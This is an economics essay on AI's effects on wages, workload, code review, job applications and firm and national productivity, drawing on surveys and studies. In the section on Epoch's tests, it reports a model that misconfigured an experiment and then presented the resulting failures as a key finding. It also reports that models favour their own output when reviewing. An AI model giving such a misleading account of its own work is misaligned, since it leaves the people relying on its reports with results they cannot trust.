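If workers had turned their saved time into more output, some of the benefit might have reached their pay, but Danish records show no sign of this so far. Chatbot users earned more than similar people who had not used one, by about 9% if their employer encouraged it and 4% if not, but this gap existed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' pay changed after the release. By the end of 2024, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their estimates rule out one larger than 2%. Daily users and people who saved more than an hour a day had no detectable gain either.

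The average user saved only 3% of her hours, so a limit of 2% means that employers did not pass on the whole saving as higher pay, but could have passed on up to two-thirds of it. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), put the limit at 1%, which would mean they passed on at most a third.

Workers' own estimates are much lower. In the Danish survey, 97.7% of chatbot users said the tools had not changed their earnings. The average estimated gain was about 0.05% where employers did not encourage chatbots and 0.19% where they did. Compared with a time saving of 3%, this means that roughly 2% to 6% of the saving passed through to earnings. For the analyst, whose three hours are worth $150 a week to her employer, that would be $3 to $9 a week.

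Pay can stay still even when output rises, and there are several plausible reasons:

- **Wage rules.** Many employers set pay by grade or review it once a year. This cannot be the full explanation, because Danish software developers negotiate pay with their own firms, while most teachers are on national scales, and neither group gained.
- **Who owns the advantage.** A firm raises pay when it fears losing someone to a rival. If the extra output comes from software that any firm can buy, the rival can give the same tool to somebody cheaper. Economic theory suggests that workers who found their own ways to use AI should do better, but in Denmark they had no gain either.
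- **Easier work.** People may accept the same wage for a more pleasant job, which makes the rest at the desk a kind of pay.
- **Lower prices.** If competing firms all save time, their customers may end up with most of the benefit.

There may also have been little extra output to share. Workers may overestimate how much time they save, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check for extra output because their data on firms' finances stop in 2022. The pay records also do not establish how workers used any time they saved.

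Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since late 2022, especially IT support and office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Chatbots may have helped them learn the new job, or people may find chatbots handy while settling into a new job. The comparison group also includes everyone who stayed in their occupation, and people often change occupation because the new one pays better, so AI's share of the 12 points could be small.

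### Why the saving stays out of sight

Because so little of the gain reaches her pay, the analyst has a good reason to keep quiet about it. If she tells her manager, she might earn a few dollars more a week but lose up to three hours of rest. Even if she values that rest at only half her wage, it is worth $75 to her, so she would need to receive about half the gain as extra pay to make telling worthwhile. She might also fear that the firm will decide it needs fewer analysts.

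Nearly a third of workers hide their AI use from their employer, Braun (2025) reported in *Employees are using AI at work but hiding it from their bosses*. In a survey by the software company Ivanti, covered by Startups Magazine, workers' reasons included enjoying a "secret advantage" (36%) and worrying that their job might be cut (30%). Lockey and Gillespie found that 61% of employees avoided saying when they had used AI and 55% presented its work as their own. These figures are probably higher because of how the question was asked. Someone can be open about using AI in general and still not mention it on a particular report.

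Concern for their reputation may also lead workers to hide their use of AI. In a 2026 experiment by Atlassian, 961 American office workers judged the same email summarising a business proposal, and those who thought the writer had used AI tended to see that person as lazy. Atlassian sells teamwork software and has an interest in companies talking openly about AI. But if colleagues do react this way, hiding AI use is safer even for someone with an excellent manager.

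Employers can also miss the saving even when nobody hides it. The analyst's report still arrives every Friday, and a manager who sees only the report cannot tell whether it took five hours or two. Small savings are hard to use, too. If each person on a team of twelve saves 1.2 hours a week, the total is more than 14 hours, over a third of a full-time job, but nobody has even a morning free. To use those hours, the manager would have to know about them and then move tasks between people.

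The Danish, Korean and office-software data all predate the agents of 2026, which can produce a whole report while the analyst does something else. In a survey of 8,989 regular AI users, BCG (2026) found that 42% of office staff without management duties said they saved at least a full working day a week. That is far more than the Danish or Korean averages, partly because the survey leaves out occasional users and perhaps because the tools have improved. Two-thirds of these staff had little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and more than half did not put it into strategic work. This is not evidence that they wasted it, because work such as answering a customer's letter is useful without being strategic. BCG also has an interest in the finding, since it earns money by helping companies reorganise.

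A manager may never notice that an analyst saves one hour a week, but she will probably notice if the analyst finishes the week's work by Thursday. She then has to find the analyst something useful to do, allow some rest, cut the job or ask for more reports. If an agent writes the reports, she could ask for ten times as many without using up much of the analyst's week, and most of the extra work would fall on whoever has to read them.

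## Whether faster work helps or burdens the people who receive it

Most office work goes to someone else, who has to read, check or approve it before anybody benefits. The sender may save hours without making the recipient's day any easier. The sender's gain can disappear if the recipient is too busy to handle more work or has to fix what arrives. It can also disappear if the work competes for a prize that someone would have won anyway.

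### When the next stage cannot keep up

Suppose a software team takes 100 hours to deliver a feature, with 40 hours of coding and 60 of review and testing. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the feature takes 80 hours, or 20% less. By Amdahl's law, no coding tool could cut the total by more than 40%.

This assumes that the other 60 hours stay the same. If developers send larger changes, or changes they only half understand, the people checking them need longer. If review and testing grew by a third, from 60 hours to 80, that would cancel the whole saving.

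The gain also depends on who reviews the code. If the same people write and review it, they can deliver 125 features in the time that 100 used to take. If separate reviewers are already fully booked, the team delivers no more than before, and the extra code waits in a queue. A manager who looked only at the coders' figures would still report that their productivity had doubled.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for this effect in records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineering teams. They cover code changes, calendars and Jira, where a team opens an "issue" for each piece of work and closes it once the finished code is in use. The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare firms that had it with firms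 that did not yet.

| Change after the firm adopted | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not clearly different from zero | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not clearly different from zero | +23% |
| Issues and whole projects completed | No clear change | No clear change, and no more than about +12% |

Agents led developers to write a lot more code, but firms did not clearly finish more work. The estimates allow for a rise in completed work of at most 12%, which would be 40% as large as the rise in lines of code, and the rise could easily be zero. Chen and Stratton traced this gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

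Teams might have been packing more work into each issue, which would hide a real gain. Chen and Stratton checked by predicting how long each issue would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time had not changed. They could not rule out every hidden gain, because an issue closed with better code still counts as one issue. The firms also chose when to adopt, though Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long security checks and legal approval took. That seems plausible but is hard to prove.

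The gain did not lead to smaller payrolls either. Total employment at firms that adopted agents did not fall by more than 2.9%, although the estimate for engineers alone is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

A second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), follows individual developers further along the same chain, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share code. Each developer who adopted an AI tool was matched with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because a comparison developer from the same year might have used AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

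| Stage | Output after adopting the tools, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote about 17 times as much code but published 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of software that people can install. Demirer said in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a whole day, which may well be true of writing code.

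The figures in the top rows probably overstate the gain in total output, because Demirer and colleagues averaged each developer's percentage change, and the least active developers had the biggest changes. If one developer goes from two commits a week to four and another from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only about 13%. The figure for releases could understate the gain in value, because a team that publishes every Friday will still publish once a week even if it adds more to each version. Still, the gain shrinks at every stage, and these measurement problems probably don't explain all of the decline.

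Demirer and colleagues also estimated how easily AI's output can stand in for human effort at the next stage. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can replace another and zero when people need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The estimate was 0.25, much closer to shoes. In a simple version with two equally important inputs, that gives

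output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × review^−3)^−⅓

With one unit each of code and review capacity, output is 1. Doubling the code alone raises output to 1.21, and multiplying it by ten raises output to 1.26. More code than that adds almost nothing, since the limit is the cube root of 2, also about 1.26. But if the team doubles both code and review capacity, output doubles.

The bottleneck may only have delayed some of the extra code, which could still be useful once somebody checks it. Firms can hire or train reviewers, and according to MIT Sloan, the researchers expect better AI to ease the later stages too. The results therefore fit Graeber's view no better than they fit the view that the gains are real but delayed.

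### Work that the reader has to repair

A document that looks finished but isn't can take the person who receives it an afternoon to deal with. Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching, coined the word "workslop" for AI-made content that looks polished but has too little substance to move a task forward. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* describes their survey of 1,150 American desk workers in August and September 2025, which defined the problem without using the word. About 40% said they had received such work in the past month, and they reported spending an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each case.

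Nolan (2025) reports in *Is AI-generated ‘workslop’ to blame for a lack of productivity gains?* that just under half of workslop passed between colleagues at the same level. Of the respondents, 18% had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers.

The researchers estimate that workslop costs $186 a month per employee and more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who received workslop, since 4,000 people at $186 a month comes to about $8.9 million a year. Averaged across all staff, the cost is roughly $75 a month each.

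A later survey of 962 full-time desk workers, reported in *Workslop*, gave similar results. Of these workers, 38% had received workslop and lost about 3.4 hours a month to it. More than half (52.7%) said they had sent some, compared with 18% of the AI users in the first survey. Much of that gap is probably due to the later survey's wording, since "some amount" includes a single careless email. People were more likely to send workslop if their organisation encouraged AI use and they had little say over how they used it.

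If 38% of workers lose 3.4 hours a month to workslop, the average worker loses about 18 minutes a week. In the Danish survey, 60% of workers had used chatbots and the average user saved 3% of their working hours, which comes to about 43 minutes a week per worker. On those figures, workslop would cancel about two-fifths of the time AI saves. This comparison is rough because it sets American losses against Danish savings, but it suggests that workslop substantially reduces the saving without eliminating it.

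Both sides of that comparison rest on what people remember, and there are other reasons to think the estimated cost of workslop is too high. The surveys had no comparison group, and Axios points out that employees were sending each other bad memos and slide decks long before ChatGPT. Without AI, some of the two hours would have been spent repairing human work. Recipients also had to guess whether AI had made the document. The Atlassian experiment found that people think less of a writer they believe used AI, so they may be quick to blame a chatbot for a dull memo. BetterUp also has a commercial interest, since a company worried about careless staff and damaged trust is a likely customer for coaching. Its partnership with Stanford reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

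A report written with AI can save its author time and still lose the company time overall. If an analyst saves three hours by using AI on a report, and the report is workslop that one colleague spends 116 minutes repairing, the company is still ahead by about an hour. If two colleagues each repair it, they lose 232 minutes, more than the 180 she saved. If only one report in five is workslop, the expected loss is about 23 minutes per reader, so the company loses time on average when a report has eight or more readers.

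She has little reason to do this calculation, because she saves time while other people fix the mistakes. The risk to her reputation gives them some protection, since about half the people in the first survey thought less of colleagues who sent workslop. But they have to notice the poor work first, and a reader who trusts a wrong figure may never trace the problem back to her.

Checking a report also usually takes its author less time than it takes all its readers combined. Suppose the analyst spends 90 of her 120 minutes checking the AI's draft against the sales records. If she skips that step, she saves another hour and a half, but ten readers who each spend 15 minutes checking whether the numbers look right will spend two and a half hours in total, and they will do it less well without the records.

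In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the time spent checking AI output the "verification tax". He counts the net gain as the time saved on drafting minus the time it takes to make the draft trustworthy. He thinks earlier software avoided most of this tax. A spreadsheet could spread a typing mistake through a whole budget and a search engine could find an irrelevant source, but neither made up its results. AI can produce plausible mistakes, so the person checking needs much of the knowledge that the tool was supposed to replace.

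Frey's example is an emergency court filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, which contained citations that AI had made up. The firm's own review missed them, so the work of catching them fell to the opposing lawyers. Frey expects little gain where mistakes are costly and hard to see, and more where people can easily test the output. That fits the customer support results and the slowdown in METR's first developer trial, although newer tools have probably reversed the slowdown.

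### How much checking the best models still need

Frey's argument gets weaker as models make fewer mistakes, so it matters how good they are at ordinary office work now. Most tests of AI use questions that a computer can mark. The research group Epoch AI instead tested models on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of an employee.

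*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarised the first round in October. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or asked for revisions if a member of staff had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up would have had little reason to doubt the finding.

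The November round tested six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard on any task drawn from Epoch's own work. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

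A score of 65%, the best in October, can leave more than 35% of the work to do, because someone still has to find the faults and nothing in the document marks them. If doing the job from scratch takes five hours, a draft that takes three hours to check and fix is worth having, but one that takes six is a burden, even if most of it is right.

Epoch is a research group with exacting standards, and many offices would accept work that it would send back. The models are also improving quickly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen to other tasks as models reach the standard. If so, the burden of checking could fall quite suddenly for each kind of task, because people have to check every draft until they can rely on all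 of them to pass, even if four out of five already do.

### Contests for a fixed prize

Even flawless work can leave society no better off if it is part of a positional contest, in which people compete for a fixed prize and everyone's extra effort cancels out. Job applications are the best-studied example involving AI.

Suppose 100 people apply for one job and each spends two hours on a cover letter, for a total of 200 hours. If AI cuts the time to half an hour each, they spend 50 hours in total and one person still gets the job. That is a real saving of 150 hours, so AI can be useful even in a contest that produces nothing.

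But when letters take less time to write, it becomes worthwhile to apply for more jobs. If everyone applies for four times as many, each employer gets 400 letters and applicants again spend a total of 200 hours on letters for each job. At three minutes a letter, the employer's reading time rises from five hours to 20. Some people may find a job that suits them better because they applied more widely, which would be a benefit, but otherwise the only change is that each employer spends 15 more hours reading.

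The employer may lose information as well as time, because a good letter used to be evidence of a good candidate. Michael Spence, who thinks AI's benefits may barely show up in the statistics, won his Nobel prize partly for his theory of signalling, in which a task reveals candidates' quality when weak candidates find it harder than strong ones do.

For example, a strong candidate might need one hour to write a letter that fits the job, and a weak one four hours. If a chance at the job is worth two hours' work to each of them, only the strong candidate writes the letter, and the employer can hire whoever wrote one. If AI can write the letter for either of them in five minutes, both send one, and the employer has to choose at random. The strong candidate then loses the job half the time, and if that candidate would be worth $1,000 more to the employer, she loses $500 on average for each hire.

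In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short pieces of work, were tailored to the job advertised. Before tools like ChatGPT, employers would pay considerably more for someone who sent a tailored application, but afterwards they would not. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, because real applications probably still carry some information.

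Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a tool on the same site that writes cover letters. Workers who got access sent letters that were better tailored to the job, and employers were more likely to reply. Across the site, though, the link between a tailored letter and a reply weakened by 51%, and employers paid more attention to reviews from previous clients. The tool helped the workers who had it, mostly by making everyone's letters less useful to employers for judging applicants.

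In Spence's theory, the effort of writing a cover letter helps employers identify good candidates, even though a critic of office work might call the task pointless because nobody needs the text. Automating the letters saves applicants time, but employers then need another way to identify good candidates.

The market for apps also looks a little like a contest for people's attention. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps on four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, has grown since mid-2025, very sharply on Apple's. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a larger share of them failed to reach even a modest audience.

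That could mean that the extra apps are poor, or that people need time to discover them, and Demirer and colleagues could not tell which. People might also have switched to apps that suit them better without using more apps, although the evidence for that was weak. Something similar may be happening with books. Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that AI tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell.

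The attention that apps compete for is not strictly fixed, since a really good app can persuade people to stop doing something else or to use their phones for something new. Competition for a job vacancy or a place at Harvard is more direct, because one applicant's success comes at another's expense. Most office work is probably even less of a contest than the app market. For example, a payroll clerk who finishes early does not take anything from a clerk at another firm.

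### Letting AI do the reading

Recipients can also use AI to review code, summarise reports and sort applications. If that works, the burden on them will last only while senders have better tools than they do.

The most detailed evidence comes from a software company that strongly encouraged AI use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to the developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI.

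Total pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company filled the gap mostly with software.

| Share of pull requests that got | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |

Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment, and the typical reviewer gave roughly twice as many of these as before. By then, AI had helped write about 90% of the pull requests, so much of the code received little human attention when it was written or reviewed.

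Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-assisted change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are encouraging for automated review, but they are short-term, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they don't capture incidents, undetected defects or code that becomes hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose by 2.6 times, more than new features did. Developers may have been fixing old faults or new ones, and nobody can tell which without records of what each fix was for.

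This company's success seems to conflict with what Chen and Stratton found across 718 firms. Part of the difference comes from the company itself, which had many new projects and no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound. The studies also used different measures. He and colleagues counted the pull requests that developers opened, while Chen and Stratton also counted finished issues and projects, which come later. The company's results might have been much less impressive on those measures.

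Automated review should work best when something outside the model will expose a bad decision. Code eventually runs, and users complain if it fails, but most office documents are never tested that way. In Epoch's November test, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that bias could approve mistakes that a person would catch, especially if it also wrote the draft. Someone also has to sign a court filing or an audit, and a careful person will not do so just because one chatbot approves of another's work.

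AI summaries can remove most of this burden. The analyst's padded report took ten colleagues 20 minutes each to read, so the company lost 200 minutes to save 180. If an AI summary cuts the reading time to two minutes each, the company loses only 20 minutes and saves 160 overall. But the colleagues are then probably reading something close to the five bullet points she typed into the chatbot in the first place. Expanding those points into ten pages and condensing them again creates two chances for error. If each step gets 98% of the figures right, about 96% are still right after both, so a report with 50 figures would reach its readers with about two wrong.

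When one person uses AI to expand five bullet points into a ten-page report and the recipient uses AI to summarise it, little is wasted as long as nobody has to read the ten pages. But the report adds no value, and sending the bullet points would be quicker and safer. The same is true of forms that a company's software fills in and a regulator's software reads, because the company could send the data directly. Organisations may still keep the report because it looks more like a week's work than five bullet points do.

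AI readers are least useful in contests. An employer who has a chatbot read 400 cover letters saves 20 hours, but if the letters no longer show which applicants are able, the chatbot can't tell either. If the chatbot also favors text that resembles its own, applicants will learn to use the same model, and anyone who writes her own letter will be at a disadvantage. Employers on Freelancer.com could rely on clients' reviews instead. A firm hiring a new graduate has no such record, so it will probably need more tests and interviews, which take time from both sides and are much harder to automate.

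## What firm and national figures show

A firm that turns saved hours into useful work should sell more per worker, and a country with many such firms should produce more per hour. Economists have looked for both effects of AI by surveying executives, tracking company records and adding up workers' time savings. The effect on most firms looks small so far, and the national estimates depend heavily on what people do with the time they save.

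### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) presents the four-country survey in which most firms reported no effect. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the survey put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Central banks ran the American, British and German surveys, and in the US and Britain staff phoned the executives beforehand to confirm who they were. Such checks matter because impostors can make up as much as 80% of the respondents in paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups such as executives.

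Of these firms, 69% used some kind of AI, which could mean robots or driverless vehicles as well as chatbots. More than 90% of executives saw no effect on employment over the past three years, and 89% saw none on productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. (The "over 80%" that Imas quotes comes from the paper's first version.)

The executives could choose between no effect, a rise or fall of up to 5%, and a rise or fall of more than 5%. Yotzov and colleagues counted these answers as 0, 2.5% and 7.5%, up or down, and got an average productivity gain of 0.29%. For a firm with $20 million in sales, that would be $58,000.

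The average may be a little low, because "no effect" probably often means that the executive could not see one. If AI raised a firm's sales per employee by 1% over three years while prices and demand moved them by 10%, executives would not notice AI's contribution. The executives themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, and many of their staff keep quiet about using it.

On average, firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. About 60% expected no effect, 25% expected a gain below 5% and 12% expected a larger one. Most of the average comes from that last group, which contributes 0.9 points if each of its gains is counted as 7.5%. Counting those gains as 5.5% instead would lower the average to about 1.2%.

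Yotzov and colleagues trust these forecasts partly because the same panels have predicted their firms' sales and employment well a year ahead. That shows the executives know their businesses, but a forecast of total sales is easier to check than a forecast of AI's contribution. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, US executives expected a 2.3% productivity gain and 1.2% fewer jobs, while about 3,000 US employees expected a 0.9% gain and 0.5% more jobs.

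### The revenue that has not arrived

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, measured the gain in two ways with the same 734 finance chiefs. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker in 2025. The average answer was a rise of 2.1% at companies with 500 or more staff and 1.7% at smaller ones. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated

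implied gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

If a finance chief credits AI with 1% more revenue and 0.5% fewer staff, the implied productivity gain is 1.5%. The average implied gain in 2025 was 0.6%, about a third of what the finance chiefs reported when asked directly.

Baslandze and colleagues think the rest of the revenue will probably come later. The gains that finance chiefs reported for 2025 closely match the implied gains for 2026 in each of four broad sectors, as they would if revenue followed output by a year. But the 2026 figures are the finance chiefs' forecasts, so the match shows only that they expect the delay.

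The gap also fits the view that AI speeds up work of little value. If the analyst's whole department writes twice as many reports, a finance chief could honestly report higher output per worker even if revenue hasn't changed. The 2026 results should help distinguish this explanation from delay. The finance chiefs expected an implied gain of 1.8% for the year. If the implied gain stays near 0.6% while they keep reporting 2% or 3% more output per worker, delay will be harder to believe.

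In the survey, firms that rated developing or improving products as a very important reason for investing in AI had implied gains about 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 than firms that did not. The difference was the same for firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Firms that wanted more efficient production or lower labour costs did no better than others that year. This is what one would expect if AI raises revenue mainly through work that customers notice. The evidence is weak because it comes from only 356 firms, and finance chiefs who bought AI to win customers may be quicker to credit it for a sale.

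Most firms have also spent too little to expect a transformation. The median small firm planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026 and the median large firm $258, much of it on subscriptions. At the analyst's $50 an hour, $357 pays for about seven hours of work, so her tool would cover its cost if it freed one useful hour every seven weeks. AI can easily be worth buying at that price without visibly changing the company's sales.

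### Following firms through their records

Studies that use companies' records find larger effects than executives report, but their results make it hard to separate the effect of AI from other differences between firms that adopt it and firms that don't. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues used data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the US to estimate that AI raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment.

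Successful firms tend to adopt AI first, so comparing adopters with other firms would exaggerate the gain. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore assigned each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms. A firm in Milan may buy AI because it is well managed, but its management doesn't affect what firms in Ohio buy. The method would still mislead if the kinds of firm that adopt AI in America are growing in both America and Europe for some other reason. The gain also came from firms having more capital per worker (capital deepening), which costs money. Medium and large firms gained most.

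Danish records show a change in hiring at firms that adopted AI. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a study from Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used monthly wage records to track staff numbers at firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, extended it, and measured how far the firm later departed from it. They then compared these firms with others in the same industry that reported no AI use.

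| Group of adopters, late 2025 | Employment relative to the earlier path, compared with non-adopters |
|---|---|
| All adopters | 11% lower |
| Fewer than 100 full-time staff | About 15% lower |
| 100 or more | No clear difference |
| Occupations exposed to AI | About 25% lower |
| Other occupations | About 7% lower |

The firms did this mostly by hiring fewer people. Departures did not increase, and wages did not change. This suggests that some employers found they could manage without staff they would otherwise have hired. It is compatible with Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that chatbots had no effect on Danish workers' pay and hours, since an employer can keep existing staff on the same pay and hours and still hire fewer people.

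Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. A firm may adopt AI and slow its hiring as parts of the same plan. Projecting a path from only two years is also a weakness. A small firm that grew unusually fast in 2021–22 and then settled down would fall further below its projected path every month, and the measured gap did widen steadily. The larger fall in exposed occupations is harder to explain that way. Annual accounts for the same firms gave a range of plausible effects from about −8% to +5%, which includes no effect.

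Fewer staff would mean higher productivity only if sales held up. If the small adopters had kept sales on their earlier trend with 15% fewer people, their sales per worker would be about 18% higher. Executives report much smaller gains, so some of the expected sales growth probably didn't happen either, or the projected trend was too steep. About half of the adopters in the Danish survey said AI had not yet been profitable.

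A firm can also grow by taking customers from its rivals, which would raise its own figures without making the country richer. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers both firm growth and the distribution of the gains. At an AI company, the gain might first appear as faster research, which METR assessed at Anthropic in October 2026.

### From saved hours to a national estimate

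Another approach starts with workers and adds their savings up. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming do this with a nationally representative survey of Americans. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) sets out their method, which has four steps:

1. They asked people who had used generative AI for work in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it.
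2. They divided the answer by the hours each person had worked. The average saving was 5.4%, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.
3. They averaged over all workers, including those who did not use AI, which brought the saving down to 1.4% of hours.
4. They put the savings into a standard model of the economy's production, together with people's hours and wages, and got a 1.1% rise in productivity.

In such a model, saved hours count as extra labour, weighted by the worker's pay. Output usually rises proportionally less than labour, because the economy's buildings and machines have not grown with it.

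The researchers calculated that people were 33% more productive in each hour they used AI. AI assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of all work hours, and dividing the estimated national gain of 1.1% by the middle of that range gives about 33%. The researchers say this is in line with several randomised experiments, but it is well above the pooled estimate by Coupé and Wu, who got 17% before the stricter correction for unpublished results and about 7% after it. With those figures, the national gain would be about 0.6% or 0.25%. Workers may gain more from AI than participants in experiments do because they choose when to use it, or they may overestimate how much time it saves.

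In the first three steps, the researchers measure only time. In the fourth, they assume that workers spend all the saved time working and that this work is as valuable as their usual work. They acknowledge that workers may instead take the time as on-the-job leisure, which would improve their lives without raising productivity. A simple adjustment is to multiply the 1.1% by the share of saved time that people spend working, and again by the value of that work relative to the work they did before.

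| What happens to the saved hours | National productivity gain |
|---|---|
| All go into work as valuable as before | 1.1% |
| Two-fifths become rest, roughly as in Korea | 0.7% |
| Two-fifths become rest, and the new work is worth half as much | 0.3% |
| All go into rest or reports nobody reads | 0% |

The third result happens to match the executives' average of 0.29%, but many other combinations would produce the same number.

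The question workers answered may also exaggerate the time saved. The programmer who uses AI to build five dashboards would need 100 hours to do "the same work" by hand, but she would never have spent that long on them.

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the survey's later results, with revised figures for 2024. Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of work hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%, and the share of employed adults using generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. At the same conversion rate as before, saving 2.2% of work hours would raise output by about 1.7% if all the saved time went into useful work.

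Productivity growth depends on how much the saving increases each year, which is much less than the total saving. An increase of 0.6 percentage points over about a year and three-quarters adds roughly 0.3 points a year to productivity growth. In February 2026, The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gave a similar estimate of 0.25 to 0.5 points for the past year. It called this almost certainly too generous, since the estimate also assumed that people used all the saved time productively.

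### What lies behind the American pickup

US productivity growth picked up at about the time chatbots arrived. It averaged 1.43% a year in 2015–19 and 2.16% a year from the end of 2022 to mid-2025, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025). Their paper, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, estimates that generative AI might have raised productivity by up to 1.3% over the later period, or about 0.5 points a year. That would be around 70% of the pickup.

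Carollo and colleagues, on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, disagree. They think that AI's effect on the national figures has been small so far, and that most of the pickup has causes older than the spread of generative AI, though they expect large and lasting effects eventually. Their view also fits the timing better, because productivity was already growing faster in 2023, and even in late 2024 only about 28% of American workers had used generative AI for work in the past week.

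The size of the pickup also depends on the baseline period. In a 2026 analysis, the Kansas City Fed compared growth of about 2.5% a year between mid-2022 and mid-2025 with 1.2% a year in 2010–19. Compared with that weaker decade, the pickup is 1.3 percentage points, and an AI contribution of 0.5 points would explain only about 40% of it.

The Kansas City Fed's economists also ranked industries by their contribution to growth and added them up, starting from the lowest. The bottom industries, which make up about 64% of the economy, contributed nothing on balance, so all the net growth came from the other 36%. The biggest contributors were retail, information, professional and technical services, and property. These four also led before the pandemic, but their average contribution had nearly doubled since then.

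Productivity grew faster in industries where more firms used AI. On the fitted line, ten percentage points more adoption went with about two points more productivity growth a year, although adoption accounted for only 19% of the variation between industries. AI may raise productivity, or industries with fast-growing productivity may be quicker to try new tools. Adoption explained under 3% of the variation in how much industries contributed to the national pickup in productivity growth. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, despite lower reported use of AI.

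Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), also on the Federal Reserve's staff, ran a test closer to difference-in-differences in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They divided industries into three groups by exposure to AI and tracked each group's productivity over time. Productivity has tended to grow faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and business services, but it did so before AI as well. If AI were making a large difference, that group should be pulling further ahead, but so far the three trends have stayed fairly steady.

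The information sector might still be an exception, as the St. Louis Fed's study of it suggested. The Kansas City Fed found that the sector's gains had shifted towards data processing, hosting and publishing. Some of those companies sell computing and software for other companies' AI projects. Their faster growth could come from selling AI services, which would not show that their customers benefited much from those services.

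Many other factors could explain the rest of the pickup. The Economist pointed to tighter immigration policy, which removed many workers from less productive industries. Suppose nine workers each produce $100 an hour and a tenth produces $40. The average is $94. If the tenth worker leaves, it rises 6% to $100, even though no individual worker has become more productive. Heavy investment also raises output per hour by giving people more equipment. The Economist cited San Francisco Fed research that found underlying productivity gains were close to zero after excluding the effect of investment.

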